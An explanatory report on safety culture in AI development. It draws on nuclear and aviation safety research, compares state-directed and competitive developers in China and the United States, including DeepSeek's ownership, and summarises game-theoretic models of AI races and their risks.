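# Safety culture in state-directed and competitive corporate AI development

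## What is a safety culture, and how can an outsider judge one?

A safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine whether safety gets attention when it conflicts with output, cost or speed. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and researchers have since applied it to aviation, medicine and artificial intelligence. Safety culture matters for AI because competing companies build most of the strongest systems, under governments that want both speed and control. Competition for customers, capital and staff affects how careful these companies are, and so does state direction, in which a government sets the goals, owns or funds the developer, or can order work to start or stop. Either could make a developer more or less careful, and comparing their effects requires a way to recognise care from outside.

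The AI models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers run capability evaluations to test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes such frameworks as typically setting thresholds, naming safeguards and stating when the company would pause.

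A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so that it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model later. Or it can make an open-weight release, publishing the model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can run or alter it. Nobody can undo an open-weight release, so the company has to take most of its precautions beforehand.

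### Where the idea came from

INSAG, a group of nuclear safety experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. The phrase spread faster than agreement on its meaning, and the group set out to define it in INSAG-4, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). INSAG-4 defines a safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which appears in the radiation-protection glossary ICRPaedia (*Safety culture*, 2019), extends the idea from nuclear plants to protection and safety generally.

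"Overriding" sets a demanding standard, because the group wanted operators to declare that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. It also applied the idea to governments, so a state can fail the test as readily as a company can. Its appendix includes questions about whether regulators' budgets have kept pace with the industry's growth and whether anyone has interfered unduly in technical matters that bear on safety.

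The group expected people in the industry to read its description and answer, "But this is what we do already". It therefore proposed looking for tangible signs of attitudes that nobody can observe directly. These signs include whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, and whether managers, when safety work delays a reactor's restart, use the delay to show that safety comes first.

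James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in large organisations, thought the IAEA definition close to a "motherhood" statement, an ideal with no means of reaching it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, broke the ideal into four parts that managers could build:

- In a reporting culture, people own up to their errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, they trust the organisation to punish recklessness and spare honest mistakes. One test is whether an equally qualified colleague, in the same position, would probably have done the same.
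- In a flexible culture, authority moves to whoever knows most when work becomes intense. On American aircraft carriers, experienced non-commissioned officers steer their superiors during heavy flying.
- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and then carries out the reforms. Reason thought this the easiest part to design and the hardest to make work, because acting on the findings is the step that gets postponed.

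Together these produce what he called an informed culture, in which the people running a system know its current dangers.

Reason's best evidence concerns reporting. NASA runs a scheme under which American pilots who report an unintended violation within ten days can escape fines and licence suspension. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. Reports rose from about 400 a month to more than 2,000. At British Airways, the rate of reporting more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number of reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. But neither scheme had a comparison group. Reason also cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a reporting scheme brought more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in the accident rate.

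Reason reported that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 varied 42-fold across the world's airlines, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributed most of that difference to safety culture. He may have been right, but he did not separate the effect of culture from that of the country's or airline's wealth.

Reason wrote of culture as something managers can engineer. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warn against taking that literally. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they object to treating culture as an operating system that an organisation can install. They argue that culture determines which safety actions staff regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions and somebody has to let them stand. A junior pilot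 may feel free to overrule a senior one, but whether the override stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. They point to experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had little effect when colleagues understood the dissent as a procedural exercise.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Reason ended his chapter with an imaginary manager who checks off all four parts but may still lack a safety culture. He also thought new practices gradually change beliefs, so building the parts is a sensible way to begin. Kroll and colleagues worry more that people will see the parts in place and assume safety is solved. An AI company could set up a reporting line, a safety board and a team of internal critics within months, and on either view an outsider would learn little from their existence.

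### How careful organisations drift

Organisations can also lose a safety culture without anyone deciding to abandon it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, described the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept breaches of safety rules because earlier breaches did no visible harm. The managers and engineers who approved the *Challenger* launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes four mechanisms of drift from this research and argues that AI companies now show all of them.

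Production pressure comes from schedules, targets or rivals, and makes safety work look like delay. Suppose an evaluation team wants two more weeks to study odd behaviour in a model, and a competitor launches that morning. The team can easily end up having to prove that the model is dangerous, when the company ought to be showing that it is safe. Barkett and colleagues regard this as the same reversal of the burden of proof that occurred at NASA.

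A company that has released several models without a catastrophe may wrongly take that record as proof that its models and tests are sound. The next model is more capable, and the old tests may not cover its new abilities.

Structural secrecy occurs when an organisation's divisions and hierarchy keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, even if no one hides anything. For example, a red team, which attacks the company's own model to find its faults, writes a long report. The product manager reads the summary, and the executive who sets the launch date sees one reassuring line on a slide.

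The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Independent oversight means checks by a body that neither runs the project nor gains from its speed, and that can act on what it finds. These checks weaken as inspectors grow close to the people they inspect, as happened with American regulators and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. AI development often has little independent oversight to begin with, because the same company writes the tests, runs them and decides what result would stop a release.

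Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found such drift in every sector. This suggests that the pattern is general, but the review reveals little about how often drift ends in disaster, and their detailed cases are all famous failures. They concede that the evidence from AI companies fits drift but also fits organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that they treat companies and state programmes together, although the incentives differ. The mechanisms do not depend on a market, though. A ministry's deadline can create production pressure, and official secrecy can stop a warning from spreading, just as reporting lines can.

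### Signs an outsider can check

Outsiders rarely see the meetings in which safety wins or loses. They can still ask a few questions of any developer, private or state-run:

- Has anyone stopped or delayed a release for safety reasons?
- Does the developer publish bad news about its own models?
- Do people who object keep their jobs and their standing?
- Can the safety team overrule the product team?
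- Can outsiders verify what the developer claims?

A halted release is probably the most persuasive of these signs, because the developer gives something up by halting it, but it is hard to interpret. A developer that has never halted a release may be reckless, or it may catch faults so early that no launch is ever in doubt. Outsiders also can't see when a developer abandons a model in private, and a company whose product is late for other reasons can say the delay was for safety.

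Admitting faults makes the more honest developer look worse. British Airways collected more reports while its serious risks were falling, so counting admitted faults cannot show which developers are more careful. An absence of reported faults is no easier to interpret, since there may have been nothing to find, nobody may have looked, or somebody may have changed the measure. Kroll and colleagues recount how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test exposed its vulnerability to rising interest rates, and the risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

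The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets a fairly concrete standard for how companies treat dissenters. Its indicators of a "healthy risk culture" include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against anyone who informs the authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2026.

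Most of that evidence stays inside the company. Outsiders hear about retaliation when a case becomes public, but they don't hear from employees who kept quiet. Resignations are also ambiguous. Safety staff may leave because they have lost every argument, but a critic's public statements after leaving also show that they were free to speak. Protecting critics also doesn't guarantee them influence, since a company can treat them well and still release a model they object to.

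A safety team's power to overrule the product team depends partly on the company's structure. Under the EU code, a large company can meet part of its obligations by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This gives the executive some independence but not a veto, and even a formal veto may never be used. Reason's questions are a better guide to the actual balance of power. He asks how many levels separate the head of safety from the chief executive, and whether a safety post is a good career move or a place to put people whose careers are over.

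Kroll and colleagues find a working example in the large technology platforms, where reliability engineers use an "error budget". Leadership agrees in advance how much service failure it will tolerate, and once a service exceeds that amount, delaying new features becomes acceptable despite the cost. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to account for it afterwards. The arrangement also serves the company's own interest, because customers notice when a service goes down. A developer has less reason to adopt such a rule when the harm would fall mainly on other people.

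Outside verification can strengthen all the other signs, provided the verifier is independent and competent. The EU code requires an independent external assessor to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The same standard would exclude an inspector of a state project who answers to the ministry in charge of it. Competence is harder to secure because, as Barkett and colleagues observe, people learn to judge frontier systems by building them, so the expertise collects inside the companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) want auditors to judge the culture itself as well as check that policies exist. They borrow a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" organisations, which respond to problems with blame and denial, to "generative" ones, which look for hidden faults before they cause an incident. An auditor would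 almost certainly have to talk to a company's staff to place it on that scale.

### Why documents are weak evidence

Outsiders usually have only a company's published documents to judge it by. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, including some on risk culture, and deliberately judged the frameworks alone. They acknowledge that a careful company that writes little will therefore score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. xAI, for instance, committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary summary of a model's tests. A company may also do what it promised but do it poorly, for example by setting a danger threshold so high that the model is already released before any test reaches it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without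 independent audits.

Kroll and colleagues add that records improve safety only when staff use them to debate decisions. Otherwise the records may become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals", and enough irrelevant paperwork can hide a risk better than no paperwork would.

Outsiders may learn more from successive versions of a company's framework than from any single version, because they can compare the dates of the revisions with other events. Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company that is learning would change its rules when new safety information arrives, while a drifting company would change them when its rivals move, and its language would grow steadily more permissive. They propose this as a test for future research and have not yet carried it out.

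## Which AI developers are state-directed, and which are competitive companies?

Most leading AI developers fall somewhere between state-directed development and competitive corporate development, in which companies choose their own goals. A government that owns no part of a company can still decide where the company may sell its product or whether its engineers may travel. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the seizure of a company as "only the outer edge of a broader continuum", which starts with milder controls such as licences for computing power.

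How much a state directs a developer does not show how hard that developer is racing. A company can follow national plans while competing with its rivals, as China's leading developers do, and a ministry can push its own laboratory to beat a foreign one.

### Four questions

Four questions help to place a developer, and each of them bears on safety culture:

- Who owns the project? The owner loses money or prestige when a release is late.
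- Who sets its goals? Safety work may have to compete with sales, a ministry's target or a military deadline.
- Who can stop it? A warning has little force until it reaches somebody with this power.
- Who hears about its failures? Structural secrecy is most dangerous when bad news stays with the people responsible for the schedule.

The table applies these questions to six developers. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a public research institute, and the Technology Innovation Institute is a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models.

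| Developer | Who owns it? | Who sets its goals? | Who can stop it? | Who hears about its failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company whose founders control most votes | Alphabet | Alphabet's leaders; Washington's authority is unsettled | Its staff; government testers, by voluntary agreement; the public, when it publishes |
| Anthropic | Its shareholders | The company, as a public benefit corporation | Its leaders; Washington has restricted one model | Its staff; government testers, by voluntary agreement; the public, when it publishes |
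| Alibaba | Its shareholders, through listings in New York and Hong Kong | The company, within limits set in Beijing | Its leaders; the Chinese authorities | Its staff; regulators, through required filings; the public, when it publishes |
| DeepSeek | Mostly its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang, within limits set in Beijing | Liang; the Chinese authorities | Its staff; regulators, through required filings; the public, when it publishes |
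| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A public institute with Shanghai government backing | The laboratory and its government sponsors | The laboratory and its government sponsors | Its staff and sponsors; other researchers, through its papers |
| Technology Innovation Institute | The Abu Dhabi government | A government research council | The council | Its staff and the council; the public, when it publishes |

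Ownership is the easiest question to answer, but it can mislead. Anthropic named the state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar among its investors in 2025, but neither country directs Anthropic's research. The last column is the least certain because, in every row, staff learn of a failure first and outsiders depend largely on what the developer chooses to tell them.

### How Beijing steers companies it does not own

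Beijing could take over a private laboratory more easily than Washington could, but The Cairo Review argues that this power makes a takeover less necessary. Chinese officials can already use data rules, security reviews, model registration, state contracts and their influence over who gets computing power to turn a private laboratory into a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". The article calls this state steering.

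Local governments provide much of China's state support for AI companies. They offer office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, and this access is often the most valuable part, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. Luong also reports that Beijing subsidises customers' access to AI models because Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software.

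Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups. Graylin and colleagues found that companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can deter foreign customers. A company may therefore welcome cheap electricity from a province but refuse to sell the province a stake.

China's national policy concentrates on getting people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI+" initiative, which calls for adoption of AI applications such as smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A province can make progress toward these targets with cheap existing models, so the targets create more pressure to deploy AI quickly than to build the most capable model. This is still production pressure, and it falls on hospitals, factories and government offices as well as on developers.

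Officials' career incentives probably also lead them to welcome an early launch and worry mainly about public trouble afterwards. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders are judged mainly on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Only stability gives a leader an obvious reason for caution, and it has more to do with unrest and scandal than with the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon.

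Beijing also uses blunter methods that don't require the state to own shares in a company. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that by September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to leave. Beijing also made the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up. The travel rules give staff more to lose if they fall out with the authorities, which could discourage them from speaking openly about a model's faults.

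### Why Chinese developers still compete

China does not have a single national AI project. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a study of the country's open-weight models, found a wide range of developers with different commercial strategies. It concluded that government support contributed substantially to their success but was not the only cause.

Beijing has good reason to keep AI laboratories separate from the state. The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control", in which the government can compel a laboratory to cooperate but cannot compel it to do good research. The best Chinese developers depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. A state takeover could drive the engineers away and slow the work, even if the laboratory gained more computing power. Official policy documents reflect the same concern by promising better pay for researchers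 and support for private companies.

Chinese developers compete in a harsh market. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, cost a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although Luong notes that the two had the same score on an index of combined benchmarks. Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, so they increasingly depend on foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues saw the field narrow within a year, from more than 100 models on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025 to far fewer in 2026.

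Developers also compete for money and chips. The price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site The Information. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target during the round, partly because of these prices and partly to prepare for a possible collapse in AI investment. Shares in two of its rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, had already fallen sharply after the companies went public. A developer in this position has strong commercial reasons to release models quickly, whatever its government wants.

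Founders' goals can also differ from the state's. Liang told investors at a meeting in May 2026 that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent, according to a source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). He is pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities, while the state's AI+ plan is mainly about using AI across the economy.

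### Who owns and controls DeepSeek?

Accounts of DeepSeek's ownership differ. Graylin and colleagues call the company "partially state-owned" and think its valuation depends on expected long-term state support. Chinese business reporters, working from company registration records, describe a founder in full control. Both can be accurate, because a state can own shares in a company without having enough votes to direct it.

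DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026. Jiang reported that Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, though some observers had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round. The national AI fund, a state investor, contributed about 1 billion. According to registration records reported in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), the fund held around 0.28% of the company. The state's known share was therefore well below 1% when the Shanghai conference met that July.

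The second round raised about 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn. State investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in the first round, according to details that 智东西 took from The Information. These investors included the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities.

The 27% figure is the state's share of the money in one round, not its share of DeepSeek. The partnership through which these investors bought in holds 17.3% of the company, according to registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). 27% of that stake is about 4.7% of DeepSeek, and the national fund's earlier shares bring the state's total to roughly 5%.

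The records also provide a check on the 27% figure. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership. China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities and funds linked to China Life, CICC and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC together hold about 26%. The true state share of DeepSeek could be somewhat higher than 5%, because private funds in the partnership may also hold state money. DeepSeek has not confirmed the sums.

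Almost none of the state's shares in DeepSeek carry votes. Investors in both rounds invested through partnerships and gave up voting rights. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) names only one exception, the national AI fund in the first round. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages both partnerships (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). IT之家 (2026), in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, estimates his own holding at about 67.42%. If each share carries one vote, his holding and the partnerships' shares together give him control of about nine votes in ten.

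Liang also had more bargaining power than the investors. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted its investors, refused nearly all requests for better terms and gave them little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. Those that did invest probably learn little about faults in DeepSeek's models from being shareholders. This could change if the company goes public in Shanghai, since listed companies have to disclose more. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing.

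DeepSeek is therefore a founder-controlled company with a small state shareholding. The government's real influence over it comes from public powers it would have even without shares, such as the travel limits and export control. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), Beijing proposed new controls on 23 AI-related technologies in October 2026, and a social media account tied to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek had registered to release its models openly and license them abroad.

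### How Washington steers companies it does not own

The American government has fewer formal powers over its AI companies, but it is a large customer, and the companies want its help with chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets. This gives officials leverage even when they have no legal power to give orders. The Cairo Review calls the result "soft nationalization", in which private owners keep their companies while the government gains more influence over how the companies use their models.

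A dispute over a military contract in early 2026 showed how a customer can try to set a developer's goals. Anthropic had already placed Claude in classified government systems, but it refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier ruling out uses that the law allowed. The refusal limited speed and military advantage, as a strong safety culture sometimes must, but it also put a private company in the position of overruling an elected government on defence. People who favour more careful AI development can reasonably disagree about whether the company or the government should decide.

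In military and intelligence work, American developers are closer to their government than Chinese ones are to theirs. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use American companies' models, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry. But outsiders are less likely to hear about military work in China, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

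Export controls influence the industry less directly. The US government limits American chipmakers' sales of advanced chips to China, which helps American AI developers keep their lead. The controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. People in the Chinese industry told Graylin and colleagues that chips from Huawei, the leading domestic supplier, were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese developers still train their largest models mostly on Nvidia-class hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

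The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department's national laboratories are to combine their supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it and build AI agents that help with research. The order compares the project's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government chooses the scientific goals and supplies data and computers, but private companies still build the frontier models for their own purposes.

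Governments also influence companies by setting national aims. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and The Cairo Review criticises a June 2026 order on frontier models for its insistence on "global AI dominance". An official aim of beating China gives executives a patriotic reason to reject delays and makes officials who ask for them look as though they are helping a rival, though it doesn't compel a company to release anything. AI companies sometimes encourage this thinking. The Cairo Review article faults Anthropic for combining two separate claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States must stay decisively ahead.

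The US government may yet become a part-owner of the leading AI developers. It has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in those developers. DeepSeek's case suggests the terms of such a stake would matter more than its size. A small holding with a board seat could give officials more influence over safety decisions than a large one without voting rights.

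### Government projects at the frontier

No government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project. The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China's best come from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. A secret government project is possible, but it would be hard to hide the enormous data centres it would need, or the hiring of many of the few people who can train such models. Some people in the United States have proposed a national project to build artificial general intelligence, but the government has not adopted the idea.

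Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Technology Innovation Institute answer most directly to a government among the developers in the table. They are useful but limited evidence because their models trail the best private ones, and a laboratory behind the frontier faces fewer hard decisions about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Evidence about full state direction has to come from partial cases like these and from government-run programs in other technologies, such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight.

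## Why would competing companies cut safety, and by how much?

A company in a race has a reason to cut safety when safety work takes time and the first to finish gains the most. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of such races that show what strengthens or weakens this incentive. The models can't measure how much safety real companies give up because of competition, since the results depend on assumptions about prizes and dangers that nobody has yet observed.

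### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model, which a journal published in 2016, works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.
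2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 therefore has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which the model calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

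How much a company minds losing the race (e) depends on the market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that a company would mind less if being first brought little advantage, or if a disaster threatened the wider economy that the company depends on.

Suppose two teams race, µ is 2 and e is 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by one point, which lowers its overall chance of winning safely by half a point. At full safety the gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

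Now suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, and each knows only its own. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, each sets its safety level at half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.8, wins, and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team knows that its rival has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would give the rival a score of 1.0. The stronger team therefore lowers its own safety level to 0.6 to keep up, and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams could have, the risk is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both teams know both.

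With five teams, the same three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. An uninformed team has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Extra risk hurts a team only if it wins, so cutting safety does it less expected harm than with two teams, while the gain is just as large. The risk also depends heavily on how much teams mind losing. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five uninformed teams falls from 60% to 20%.

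In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race usually becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams know each other's capabilities, but both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. When skill matters little and teams don't much mind losing, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

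The model assumes that each team makes one decision and that one team wins everything, but AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to each other.

### The contest and the shared danger

The economist Gan (2026) models the speed of development more directly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He considers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, each lab divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later AI models less dangerous, so a lab that hurries reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

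In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A rule that set the same pace for every lab to maximise their combined payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%. Labs would nearly halt capability research, devoting 0.06% of their computing power to it, compared with 50% when they race. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best possible result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

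Racing labs move faster than the common rule for two reasons. The first is the commercial contest. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the market's main prize, compared with one in three if all finish together. The second is the hazard externality. Each lab ignores the part of the danger from its own speed that falls on others, so with three equal labs, each counts only a third of the danger it adds.

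Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the industry's cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.0025. A racing lab delays only if the month removes at least about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 reflects the ordinary preference for earlier profits, 0.005 comes from the hazard externality and 0.075 from the contest.

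Dividing the resulting risk between the two forces is harder because each makes the other worse. Removing only the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing only the externality lowers it to 33%. These reductions add up to more than the gap between racing and the common rule, so each force's share depends on which one Gan removes first. He reports both orders and their average, and repeats the calculation for a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 25% risk.

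| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | about 6% | about 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |
| Hazard externality's share, average of the two orders | 35% | 56% |

The contest is therefore the larger cause if AI is extremely dangerous, and the externality is somewhat larger if the danger is more moderate.

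Gan also tests ways of slowing the race. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace alone, its two rivals slow only partly, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound every lab. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs offset some of the benefit by increasing their capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. This is why he expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that sets no limit on speed.

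More labs make the race faster. Two labs would take almost 28 months, with a 53% risk, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81% risk. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't in itself add danger. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Publication has the opposite effect. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry forward. Each would then bear the full danger of its own research, and all would slow to the common rule's pace. Real publication is far from this ideal because labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read the results. An open-weight release shares a finished model but not necessarily the research behind it. Gan's model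 also covers only the danger of losing control of AI, not the harm people could do with published work.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents his figures as a scenario, and his most important inputs are assumptions. He took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model chose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it can't show that they will.

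No contest of any strength produces the assumed behaviour if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, which would fall below that limit. He argues that the risk in his model should be higher because the model assumes a fast takeoff. Even so, his division between the contest and the externality is unreliable for a reader who thinks the danger is low. If the contest is removed first, its share falls to 35% at a full-speed risk of 15% and to zero at about 12%.

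Labs still race at these limits. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength but shortens the takeoff to a year or less, labs put as much computing power into capability research as the model allows.

The case for slowing down also depends on safety researchers using the time well. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the world's exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow development. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule seems more reliable than any single percentage, because it depends mainly on rivals remaining free to respond.

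### When does a race stop?

The threat of catastrophe can itself lead companies to slow down, since a company that causes one loses its own profits too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety knowledge can handle. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

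The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profits from speed. When the risk is relatively low, both firms race. When it is relatively high, racing can't last, because a firm does better by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. In between, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will do it only if it expects the other to do the same.

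In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. Racing is the only outcome when danger is below 0.5 on the model's scale. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are possible, and above 1, pacing is still possible but racing is not. At 0.9, a leader facing a rival that never slows will race, because racing earns it 0.3448 and slowing briefly earns 0.3396, only about 1.5% less. If it expected the rival to slow in return, it would pace.

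Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its newest model until release can build a lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, pacing therefore works only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company could shorten that delay. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that when firms get only very unreliable news of each other, they may race until disaster is certain.

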